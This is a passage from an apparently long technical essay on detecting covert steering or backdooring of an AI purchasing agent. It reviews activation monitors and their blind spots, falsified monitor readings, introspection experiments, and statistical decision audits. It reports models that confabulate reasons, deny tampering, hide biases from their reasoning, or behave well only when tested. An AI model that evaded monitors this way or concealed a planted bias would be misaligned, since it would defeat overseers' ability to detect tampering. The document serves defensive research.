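*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (ICLR 2026) also finds that faithfulness corresponds partly to linear directions in the middle and later layers. Steering along these directions restored monitorability at rates up to 46%, with side effects below 5%. So activations contain some information about whether a trace is faithful, but this finding does not come close to providing a dependable test for a single purchase. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes also learned from hints in the prompt. A steered agent receives no hint, and these probes may respond to signs of hint-following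 that steering does not produce.

### Activity unlike normal use

A monitor that looks for anything unusual does not require the company to guess the attacker's aim, and there is a theoretical reason to expect steered activations to be unusual. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly general assumptions, steered activations almost surely differ from those any prompt could produce. A model has a finite number of possible prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of these points almost never produces another exactly. But the theorem only rules out exact matches, so a steered state could still be too close to natural ones for a practical monitor to tell them apart.

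Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a practical monitor of this kind. It examines how the residual stream changes between layers at the end of the prompt:

δ = h(next layer) − h(this layer)

The monitor estimates the normal mean and spread of every entry in δ from 200 clean examples. For a new prompt, it measures how far each entry is from its mean, in units of the normal spread, and combines the results from all layers into one score. It needs no trusted copy and no examples of attacks, and it slows the model by less than 0.1%.

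Min and colleagues tested the monitor on 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor. With the monitor running, triggered prompts succeeded less than 1% of the time on average on two of the four models. The monitor also blocked 12% to 16% of clean prompts, although the researchers had aimed for 10%. At that rate, a company with 1,000 clean orders would have to investigate 120 to 160 false alarms.

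The averages for the other two models, 1.3% and 4.2%, each leave out one combination in which the attack still succeeded about 77% of the time. Those two models behaved as if triggered even on clean prompts, so their normal and triggered activations overlapped. A constant lean towards B would cause the same problem if it was already there when the company collected its 200 examples, because the monitor would learn it as normal.

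Looking in every direction at once also makes a small push harder to detect. Suppose δ has 4,096 entries that vary independently. The squared distance from normal then averages 4,096 and typically varies by about 90. A probe for one known direction would clearly detect a push of three standard deviations along it, but that push adds only 9 to the squared distance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests whether trusted data can account for an output instead of measuring distances between activations, and reports AUCs of at least 0.98 on backdoored language models. Neither this paper nor Min and colleagues tested steering.

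### A high AUC can hide a useless alarm

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a promising probe can perform badly once someone sets an alarm threshold. In one test, an agent read tool results containing planted instructions, and a monitor predicted whether the agent would follow them. The monitor's AUC was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%. On two other benchmarks, monitors with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 did better, catching 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting.

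AUC measures how well a monitor ranks all cases, but a company that can tolerate few false alarms acts only on the highest-scoring ones, where the monitor may do much worse.

Taking more readings per order also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the monitor takes ten independent readings per order, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company should therefore set its threshold for a whole order instead of a single token. Gao calculates that the company needs at least 59 independent clean cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean orders, which could be a year's purchases.

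### Do the original activations matter?

Gao also proves that activations contain no information beyond the text when an unaltered model computes them in the ordinary way. The text and the weights determine the activations, so anyone with both could in principle recompute them. Tampering makes the activations depend on the push as well, so the extra term in the earlier information bound can be greater than zero.

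In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much the original activations add in practice. In their main task, four models with 12 to 32 billion weights judged whether the writer of a forum post was in the wrong. Each model answered with one letter and no written reasoning, once normally and once with a hint about the user's opinion. The researchers kept the cases where the second answer agreed with the hint, and the monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the answer.

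The monitor was a small add-on to the model that switched on only after the model had answered. It could use all the activations from the exchange but could not affect the answer. The researchers trained one monitor on the original exchange and three others on altered copies: one with a paraphrased prompt, one with the same words packed into a single message, and one with an added system prompt saying that this was a replay. All four had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives their AUCs and that of a simple baseline that used only the model's original confidence in its answer.

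| What the prediction used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from the original exchange | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Activations from the same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Activations with a system prompt added | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Activations from a paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| The model's original confidence only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

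The original activations gave the best average result for every model, but their advantage over the best altered version was at most 0.014, and for Gemma-4-12B it was too small to rule out chance. In a second task, two of the models decided whether to accept a code change after reading a planted instruction to accept it. The original activations again did slightly better than the altered versions. For Gemma-4-12B, the simple confidence measure scored even higher, though that difference could also be due to chance.

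The advantage was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the prompt changed whether the hint mattered. All methods did worse on these cases, and the AUC of the confidence measure fell by as much as 0.275. Original activations also helped when the monitor saw only the run without the hint and had to predict whether adding the hint would change the answer.

Original activations may still matter for detecting tampering, despite these results. The hints and planted instructions were in the text, so they had the same influence whenever the model reread it. A steering vector is not in the text, so a clean model that reads the same words will not reproduce it.

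A preliminary experiment in the same paper is closer to tampering. Oldfield and colleagues added a fixed random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations at the token where it answered, with either a positive or a negative sign. Monitors learned to identify the sign, although the text contained no information about it. A monitor that worked from a clean replay could only have guessed. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a change that the text does not, but the monitors had trained on that exact vector, and a defender would not normally have the attacker's vector to train on.

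### Readings from a tampered process

An attacker who controls the serving software may also control what the monitor receives. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. The plug-in can record activations for a monitor or alter them to steer the model. A configuration file specifies which layers to record or steer, and the plug-in adds only a small delay. Both functions have legitimate uses, but an administrator who can set up the monitor may also be able to steer the model through the same plug-in.

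The monitor's readings also pass through this software, so they may differ from the numbers the model computed. An abnormal reading is still a reason to investigate, but a normal one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Someone who altered only the weight file, before the company installed it, could not tamper with the readings in this way. In that case, the main danger is that the company uses the altered model's readings as its baseline.

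The company can run the recorded prompt and trace through a trusted copy of the model and apply its probe to the copy's activations. If the copy runs on a separate machine with its own administrators, the attacker no longer controls the readings. The probe should detect influences in the text almost as well this way as on live activations. Oldfield and colleagues carefully matched the software and numerical settings and found that monitors trained on replayed activations performed almost identically to monitors trained on live ones, so they used replayed activations in their main experiments.

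A steering vector added on the live server will be missing from the copy, so the company has to compare the copy's readings with something from the live agent. One option is to read the copy just before the reasoning begins, when it has processed only the instructions and listings, which the attacker cannot edit. If the copy leans towards A at that point and the live agent orders from B, something later changed the outcome. That could be honest reasoning, so the company also needs to know how often the copy departs from its early leaning when it completes orders itself. A later reading is less useful, because by then the trace may have swayed the copy towards B.

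Using a second model also loses most of the savings a probe offers. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost. A replay takes less computing time because a model reads text faster than it writes it. Replaying every order would add roughly a fifth to a third to the computing time, and the company would also have to keep a second set of weights loaded on another machine. If a live probe selected 5.5% of orders for replay, as in Anthropic's trial, the extra computing time would be 1% to 2%. The company should also replay some random orders, in case someone has falsified the readings that the live probe uses.

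### A small shift over many orders

Suppose the company takes one reading per order along the decision direction, just before the reasoning begins. Normal readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tampering shifts the mean by 0.5 towards B. An alarm set at 3 would flag about 0.13% of normal orders. A tampered reading has to be 2.5 standard deviations above its mean of 0.5 to reach 3, so the alarm would catch only about 0.6% of tampered orders.

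Averaging readings makes the shift much easier to detect. If the readings are independent, the average of n readings has a standard error (its typical random variation) of 1/√n. For 100 readings this is 0.1, so a shift of 0.5 is five standard errors from the normal average. An alarm set at an average of 0.3 would catch about 98% of tampered batches of 100 orders and go off for about 0.13% of normal batches.

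This calculation assumes that the readings are independent, but orders from the same week may share listings, prices and wording. If every pair of readings has a correlation of ρ, the standard error is

√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

With a correlation of only 0.05 between readings, the standard error for 100 readings is 0.24, and the shift is about two standard errors from normal instead of five. Collecting more such readings barely helps, because the standard error never falls below √0.05, or about 0.22. The company would do better to spread its readings over different products and months.

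It also assumes that the company knows the normal mean exactly. If the company estimated the mean from only 100 clean orders, the error in that estimate would reduce the shift to about 3.5 standard errors. The normal mean must also stay the same. An honest model update or an improvement in B's reviews could move the average just as tampering would.

The push must also be present in every order. If it affects one order in ten, the average shifts by 0.05, and the company needs about 10,000 orders for that shift to reach five standard errors.

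If the company has a suitable probe for each supplier, it doesn't have to know in advance which one the attacker favours. With 1,000 suppliers and no tampering, an alarm set at three standard errors would go off once or twice per batch on average. Set at five standard errors, it would go off about once every 3,500 batches.

The company can remove much of the ordinary variation by running the same order through a trusted copy and subtracting the copy's reading from the live agent's. Both models process the same listings, so differences between orders largely cancel, leaving mainly rounding differences and the push. If rounding produced a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift of 0.5 would be ten standard deviations from normal in a single order. This method uses the same principle as matching activation fingerprints, and it works only if the live readings are genuine.

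## Can the model itself notice the interference?

An activation monitor needs access to the model's internals and usually a record of normal readings. Asking the agent whether anyone has interfered with it needs neither. Some models answer correctly some of the time, but researchers have mostly tested them by injecting a strong, easily named concept and telling them to watch for it.

### Injecting a concept

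The standard test is concept injection, which Lindsey (2026) ran on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for similar requests about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its neural activity and would do so in half the trials. The model was asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about, while Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream from just before the question to the end of the answer.

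A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it had noticed an injection, and named the concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model steered toward bread, for example, could see that it was writing about bread and infer that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

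Weak injections mostly went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Sometimes the model denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it reported nothing unusual and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Explaining the experiment beforehand also seems to matter. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. A purchasing agent at work gets no such explanation, and normally nobody asks it whether it notices anything unusual.

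### Accepting words it did not choose

In another experiment relevant to cover stories, Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say which word came to mind, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test but added the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, before the filled-in answer. Opus 4.1 was less likely to say the word was unintended. It sometimes said it had meant the word and made up a reason for thinking of bread. This did not happen when the vector was added only after the answer or did not match the filled-in word. The model therefore seems to check an answer partly against its earlier activations, and someone who changes those activations can make an answer the model didn't write look intended.

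Suppose the company asks its purchasing agent whether it meant to order from supplier B. If someone tampered with the agent before it ordered to make it favor B, its earlier activations will be consistent with the order, and it will probably say yes. Like the agent's reasoning trace, that answer could be true and still leave out the tampering.

### Training a model to detect steering

Models get much better at detection after training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, to report injections of 500 concepts. The training also included runs with random noise and runs with no injection, where the right answer was that nothing had happened. They tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the concept in 71.2% of them.

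None of the seven models falsely reported an injection on untouched input in the main test. In further tests, Gemma 2 9B reported an injection 6% of the time when it received random noise of the same size as a concept vector. The researchers count these reports as errors, though a company would probably want to know about noise too. Gemma failed more seriously when they trained and tested it with injections a quarter of the way up its layers, reporting an injection on every run, including untouched ones.

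The trained models had learned to recognise a particular family of vectors. Gemma detected about 90% of vectors that pointed in much the same direction as those in its training, but less than 10% of equally large vectors built in ways that gave them quite different directions. A company can't count on an attacker's vector resembling the ones it trained the model on.

Detecting steering also did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five of the models factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer, and compared how often the steering succeeded before and after the detection training.

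| Model | Injections detected, before training | Injections detected, after training | Push to wrong answer succeeded, before training | Push to wrong answer succeeded, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

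All five models became easier to steer after the training. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models too incoherent to give a usable answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong one. The researchers also found that the training teaches later layers to turn many different injected vectors towards one shared direction, which triggers the report but does not cancel the steering.

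The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of arithmetic word problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, although the Qwen models lost much less. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, compared with 1% before. A company that trained its purchasing agent this way could get one that detects some interference but is easier to manipulate and worse at arithmetic.

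### Signals that do not reach the answer

An untrained model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then asked it whether anyone had injected a concept. The text of the first exchange was fixed, so the only evidence of the injection was in the internal results the model had stored from it.

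By default the model almost always said no. The average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier internal states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

They also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Signs of detection appeared well after the layers where they had injected the concept, peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64, and then dropped sharply before the output. So the model's internal computation distinguished injected runs from normal ones even when its answer did not.

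But the explanatory document does not reliably improve detection. On Llama 3.3 70B it lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen could detect the interference without the document when asked vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient, and it did best when meaningless filler text replaced the document. A false explanation, that researchers had retrained the model's weights, worked at least as well as the true one, so the model apparently could not tell what kind of change someone had made.

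In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation for the denials. They found internal features in Gemma 3 27B that promote the answer "No" by default. An injected vector activates many other features, each responding to a different kind of disturbance, and together these weaken the default. If they weaken it enough, the model reports an injection.

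Models acquire this mechanism when developers train them on pairs of better and worse responses. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of runs, whether or not there was one. Training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts or internal states. When the researchers removed the model's general tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

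### Detecting a change without identifying it

A model can notice that something has happened but misidentify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that steered models detected injections but often made up the concept, with "apple" as their most common wrong guess. Hints about the concept helped models name it far more than they helped them detect an injection, which suggests that detection and naming depend on different processes. Macar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that models detected injections best when the concept was injected in the middle layers, but named it better when it was injected closer to the output.

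If an agent reports an injected thought about apples, the company should take the report of an injection seriously but give little weight to the agent's claim that the thought was about apples. The agent's account of who or what the interference favours would likewise be a poor guide for an investigation.

Researchers can also test detection by asking the model where the change was. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick out which of several sentences had had its internal representation altered. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used nine sentences, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They compared OLMo 3 32B's answers with those of a simple probe on its activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was still at chance. After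 its main training, the model was right 89.6% of the time and the probe 99.1%.

The model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected the same relative strength at layer 6 instead of layer 0. The probe could find the altered sentence well above chance even in an untrained network with random weights. So a large disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to read, and a model could learn to report it without any wider view of its own computation. The disturbances were also very large, at four times the length of a typical activation vector.

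### Is it introspection or disturbance?

Many sceptics think the models are not examining themselves. A blog post, *Introspection or entropy?*, argues that steering disturbs the output in general. A model asked whether it detects an injected thought normally answers with a confident "no". If steering makes it less confident about everything, "yes" becomes more likely. The steering vector is still active as the model continues its answer, so the model then names the injected concept.

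Lindsey had tried to rule this out by asking steered models unrelated questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The models did not say "yes" more often. But that control can miss a real shift toward "yes" because the answers are obvious. A model's preference for "yes" over "no" is a difference between two scores, and adding 3 to that difference raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 95% but a 0.01% chance only to about 0.2%, which nobody would notice.

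The post therefore compares the scores directly, in 14 open models. On average, injections moved the answer about detection no further towards "yes" than they moved the answers to factual questions, though individual models differed greatly in both directions. Confident "yes" answers often shifted towards "no", which fits a general loss of confidence better than a bias towards "yes".

In the post's mismatch test, a model is injected with the vector for one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked whether it detects a thought about another, such as oceans. A model that could read the content of its own state should say "yes" more often when the two concepts match. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference.

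This is good evidence that these models did not know which concept they had received. It is weaker evidence that they detected nothing, because we would expect the same result if models detect a change without knowing its content, as Lederman and Mahowald propose.

In the comments on the post, a researcher involved in *Latent Introspection* replied that the steering was still active while the models answered, which adds noise and makes it impossible to separate recognition from a push towards the concept's name. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had switched it off. Their model's late layers still often indicated the injected concept's number in a shuffled list of nine, which a general loss of confidence would not explain. "Programming" was identified correctly almost every time, but "cats" and "bread" never were. Random noise of the same size hardly changed the answers about injection. Still,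 the researchers accept that this may show only that the concept persists in the stored activations, not that the model recognises it as foreign. The answers to some control questions also shifted considerably, especially on questions that people commonly get wrong.

Macar and colleagues reply that if a concept triggered detection only because its vector pointed towards "yes", the opposite vector should not trigger it. They took pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting and steered along the difference between the two in each direction. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. This is evidence against a simple bias towards "yes", but weaker evidence against the post's argument, since a push in either direction could disturb the output.

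Even if the detection is real, a model may not be able to tell tampering from odd input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the activations were untouched but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these prompts as injections. Even when given "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models could not distinguish injected activations from manipulated text.

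Singh and colleagues conclude that such models may be sensitive to anything irregular, and that their success does not show they monitor their own states. They note that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, without any self-awareness. That rule would still be useful to a company if it worked. For the company, whether the model is self-aware matters less than whether it confuses text with tampering, since an agent might raise the same alarm over a supplier's pushy web page as over an altered model.

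### Slight pushes on a decision

None of these injection experiments gave an agent a slight bias between two reasonable options and tested whether it noticed. The closest evidence comes from studies, reviewed by Lindsey, in which researchers gave models preferences and asked about them. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues found that models could describe such preferences even when a steering vector alone supplied them. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller model to weigh the features of options in randomly chosen proportions, which the models could then report accurately.

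So it might be worth asking the purchasing agent how much it cares about reviews relative to delivery time, and comparing its answer with a trusted copy's. A difference could reveal a changed preference even if the agent hasn't noticed any interference. But the researchers in those studies did not train the models to hide their preferences. An attacker could, and the auditing games showed how much harder that makes an investigation. An agent that has learned to weigh reviews heavily may also see this as good judgement.

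A slight push is hard to detect for statistical reasons as well. Fonseca Rivera and Africa describe the best possible detector for a known vector v, under simplifying assumptions. Its ability to detect the vector depends on

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where α is the strength of the push and Σ describes how much activations normally vary in each direction. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the number of standard deviations by which the push shifts the detector's reading. As with an outside monitor's readings, a shift of half a standard deviation would nearly always go unnoticed in a single run, while a much stronger push would stand out. Gemma's results after training followed this pattern, with detection rising from 0% at half strength to 56% at full strength and 94% at double strength.

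An outside monitor can make up for a weak signal by averaging over hundreds of orders. An agent that starts afresh with each order has to notice the interference within a single run, while also doing its job.

A constant lean towards B in the weights might be even harder for the agent to notice. Lindsey suggests in the 2025 web version of his paper that models may detect an injection when their activations differ from what they would predict in that context. If the altered weights also produce those predictions, the lean may look normal to the model.

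### When the reporting system may have changed

Someone who can alter an agent's decisions may also be able to alter what it reports about itself. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that raised detection of new injected concepts by about 75 percentage points without false alarms. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1% when they returned the features that promote "No" to their normal activity, although the injected concept was still present. Someone who retrains the weights could teach the agent to deny all tampering. A model with a secret loyalty might deny it without further training if it understood that the truth would expose that loyalty.

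An agent's denial that it has been tampered with would be weak evidence even if nobody had altered its reporting. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has tampered with its agent, and the agent detects tampering 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a denial, the chance of tampering is still about 44%. The agent would probably detect slight tampering much less often, so its denial would barely lower the company's estimate.

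Macar and colleagues recommend treating a model's report as "an auxiliary signal rather than an authority" where safety matters. The company can record any remark by its agent that something seems wrong, then replay that order on a trusted copy. It should not skip a replay just because the agent says everything is fine.

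## Can the decisions themselves give the change away?

Someone who tampers with the purchasing agent gains nothing unless more orders go to supplier B. The company can count those orders in its own accounts, without trusting the agent's reasoning, its answers about itself or any reading from the server. The attacker could make the change weaker so that the count looks normal, but then B would get fewer extra orders.

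A raw count is hard to interpret, though. B may have won 60 of the last 100 paper orders because it cut its prices in March. To find out whether the agent favors B itself or B's offers, the company can run a paired test. It gives the agent two versions of a case that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the supplier's name, and compares the choices.

### Swapping the supplier's name

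The company can give the agent a past order with two offers twice, swapping the suppliers' names the second time. One offer promises faster delivery and the other has better reviews. An agent that judges the offers picks the same one both times, so each supplier is chosen once. An agent that goes by the name picks B both times, so it has to argue for good reviews in one run and fast delivery in the other. Each argument could look fine to a monitor that reads only one trace.

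Suppose the company does this with 400 past orders. In 300 of them the agent sticks with the same offer. In 62 it picks B in both runs, and in 38 it picks A in both. Random variation should produce as many double wins for A as for B, so the company tests the difference between them:

z = (62 − 38) / √(62 + 38) = 2.4

If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.6% of the time.

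In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 12 ordinary models, using pairs of products that met the same requirements. They swapped the websites the products appeared to come from, and showed every version in both orders so that position could not favour either site. Models chose a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried the name of a site they preferred.

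Such tests need a control, because models react to almost any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that a reasoning model changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The company should therefore look at the direction of the changes as well as their number, and repeat the test with two invented supplier names to see how much changing any name affects the decisions.

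A name swap can also miss a real bias. If the tampering makes the agent give more weight to reviews, it will choose the better-reviewed offer whichever name that offer carries. B still gains orders as long as its reviews are better than A's. To catch this, the company has to vary the features of the offers separately. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* describes a suitable design, with 500 scenarios for each product category. Each scenario shuffles the positions of eight products and randomly changes their prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags, so the company can estimate how much each feature affects the agent's choices.

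An estimate of how much weight an agent gives reviews isn't suspicious by itself, because there is no correct weight. Honest agents can also have extreme preferences. In the experiments by Cherep and colleagues, one model favoured the cheaper of two equally rated products by 93 percentage points, while price moved people's choices by about 9 points in the basic version of the test. The company therefore needs to compare the estimate with an earlier measurement of its own agent.

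### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

The company knows which supplier names to swap, but it may not know which other features to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such features. One language model reads 30 sample cases and proposes features that might influence a decision, and another writes two versions of many cases for each feature. The model under test then decides both versions. The system reports a feature if it has a statistically significant effect but the tested model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

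The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions and found 52 such biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion instead of a majority one. In one pair of applications, the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. For 17 of the 52 biases, the reported 95% confidence interval includes zero, probably because the intervals ignore the pairing of the cases, which the significance test uses.

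To test whether the system could find a deliberate bias, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour some feature and to keep this out of its reasoning. The system found 34 of 40 such biases and always got the direction right. It missed the other six because its checker wrongly classified the reasoning as citing the feature. A company looking for tampering could leave out that check, because a lean towards B matters whether or not the agent mentions it. The planted biases came from written instructions, so this result doesn't show how well the system would find a slight change to weights or activations. The system also can't find a bias that the first language model doesn't propose.

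### How many decisions it takes

Suppose that fair choices between A and B would split evenly. The number of independent decisions needed to detect a lean is

n = [(1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the fair share of 0.5 and p₁ is B's actual share. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real lean. If the company checks 50 suppliers at once, it should allow each a false-alarm chance of only 0.1%, which raises the number of decisions needed.

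| B's actual share | Decisions needed for one suspected supplier | Decisions needed per supplier when checking 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | about 420 |
| 55% | about 780 | about 1,700 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 10,700 |

Halving the lean roughly quadruples the number of decisions. A busy company might notice a 60% preference within weeks and never notice 52%.

Tampering is harder to detect when decisions are rare. If the agent awards 12 large contracts a year between evenly matched bidders, at least 10 must go the same way before the result is significant at the 5% level. An agent that chooses B 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of reaching that threshold in any one year. Yet one of these contracts could be worth more to a dishonest supplier than a thousand paper orders.

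The company can test the agent on hundreds of altered past contracts instead of waiting for new ones. But a backdoored agent may behave well only in tests, as Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. So the company should base its test cases on real orders, send them through the same server at ordinary times, and have its own software discard the resulting purchases.

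A bias that appears only in certain cases nearly disappears in the total. If the agent gives B 60% of the orders in a category that makes up a tenth of all orders, and splits the rest evenly, B's overall share is 51%. The company needs about 19,600 decisions to detect that. If it instead sorts its orders into ten equally common categories and tests each one separately, it needs about 3,300 decisions, or 330 per category, even with a stricter threshold to allow for the ten tests. This works only if one of the company's categories happens to match the attacker's.

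Counting decisions is an impractical way to detect a narrow backdoor. If one order in 1,000 always goes to B and the rest are split evenly, B's share is 50.05%, and detecting that would take almost 8 million decisions. The company would have to rely on replays and audits instead, or limit the damage any single order can do.

### A second decision from the same inputs

The company can also have a second model, or a person, choose from the same instructions and listings without seeing the agent's choice or reasoning. If both choose evenly and independently between equal offers, they will disagree half the time, so one disagreement means little. But if the agent instead gives B 60% of the orders, it will have chosen B in 60% of the disagreements. Detecting this takes 194 disagreements, or about 390 orders. That is twice as many orders as a direct count needs, but the company no longer has to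 assume that a fair split is 50–50, because a legitimate reason to favor B, such as a discount, should sway both.

When one offer is clearly better, honest deciders should nearly always agree, and even a single disagreement deserves a look.

The second model should come from a different developer, although that doesn't make it fully independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Each extra judge therefore adds little, as with correlated readings from an activation monitor, and the three models provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open models.

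Shared errors are a serious weakness when the company wants to know whether a decision was good, but they matter less for detecting tampering. If both models prefer B for the same innocent reason, they agree, and tampering with only one of them still produces extra disagreements. The exception is poisoned public text that both developers used for training, because it can shift both models the same way.

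### Why the reviewer should not see the reasoning first

A reviewer who reads the agent's argument before deciding may just accept it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along with an AI's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted them, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

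| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. These figures only partly support that, because the traces mostly increased acceptance of right answers. Each condition had 25 participants, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But the purchasing agent's trace may contain no mistake to catch, in which case a good argument for B may only make approval more likely.

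A larger experiment shows how far a model can move people's choices when all the options are acceptable. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the chatbot came with a warning and visible "Sponsored" labels, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A tampered purchasing agent's reasoning will probably have a weaker effect, because it need not be written to persuade, as the chatbots' messages were.

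Other evidence is mixed. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye-tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were judging, but acceptance rates did not change significantly. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that detailed explanations raised trust but also led programmers to overrule the AI more often. AI reviewers are suggestible too. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge that could check the facts with tools still reversed about one in ten of its correct verdicts because of a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work.

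The safest order is for the reviewer to record a choice first and read the agent's reasoning only if the two disagree.

### Honest models are biased too

These tests would often flag models that nobody had tampered with if the company treated every bias as tampering. Song and colleagues found that all 12 models they tested preferred some websites and avoided others when searching for products, hotels and research papers. When a preferred site's item met one requirement fewer than an avoided site's item, and the model selected only one of them, it typically selected the worse item 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the avoided site had the worse item. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models from some developers consistently got better deals as buyers than models from others.

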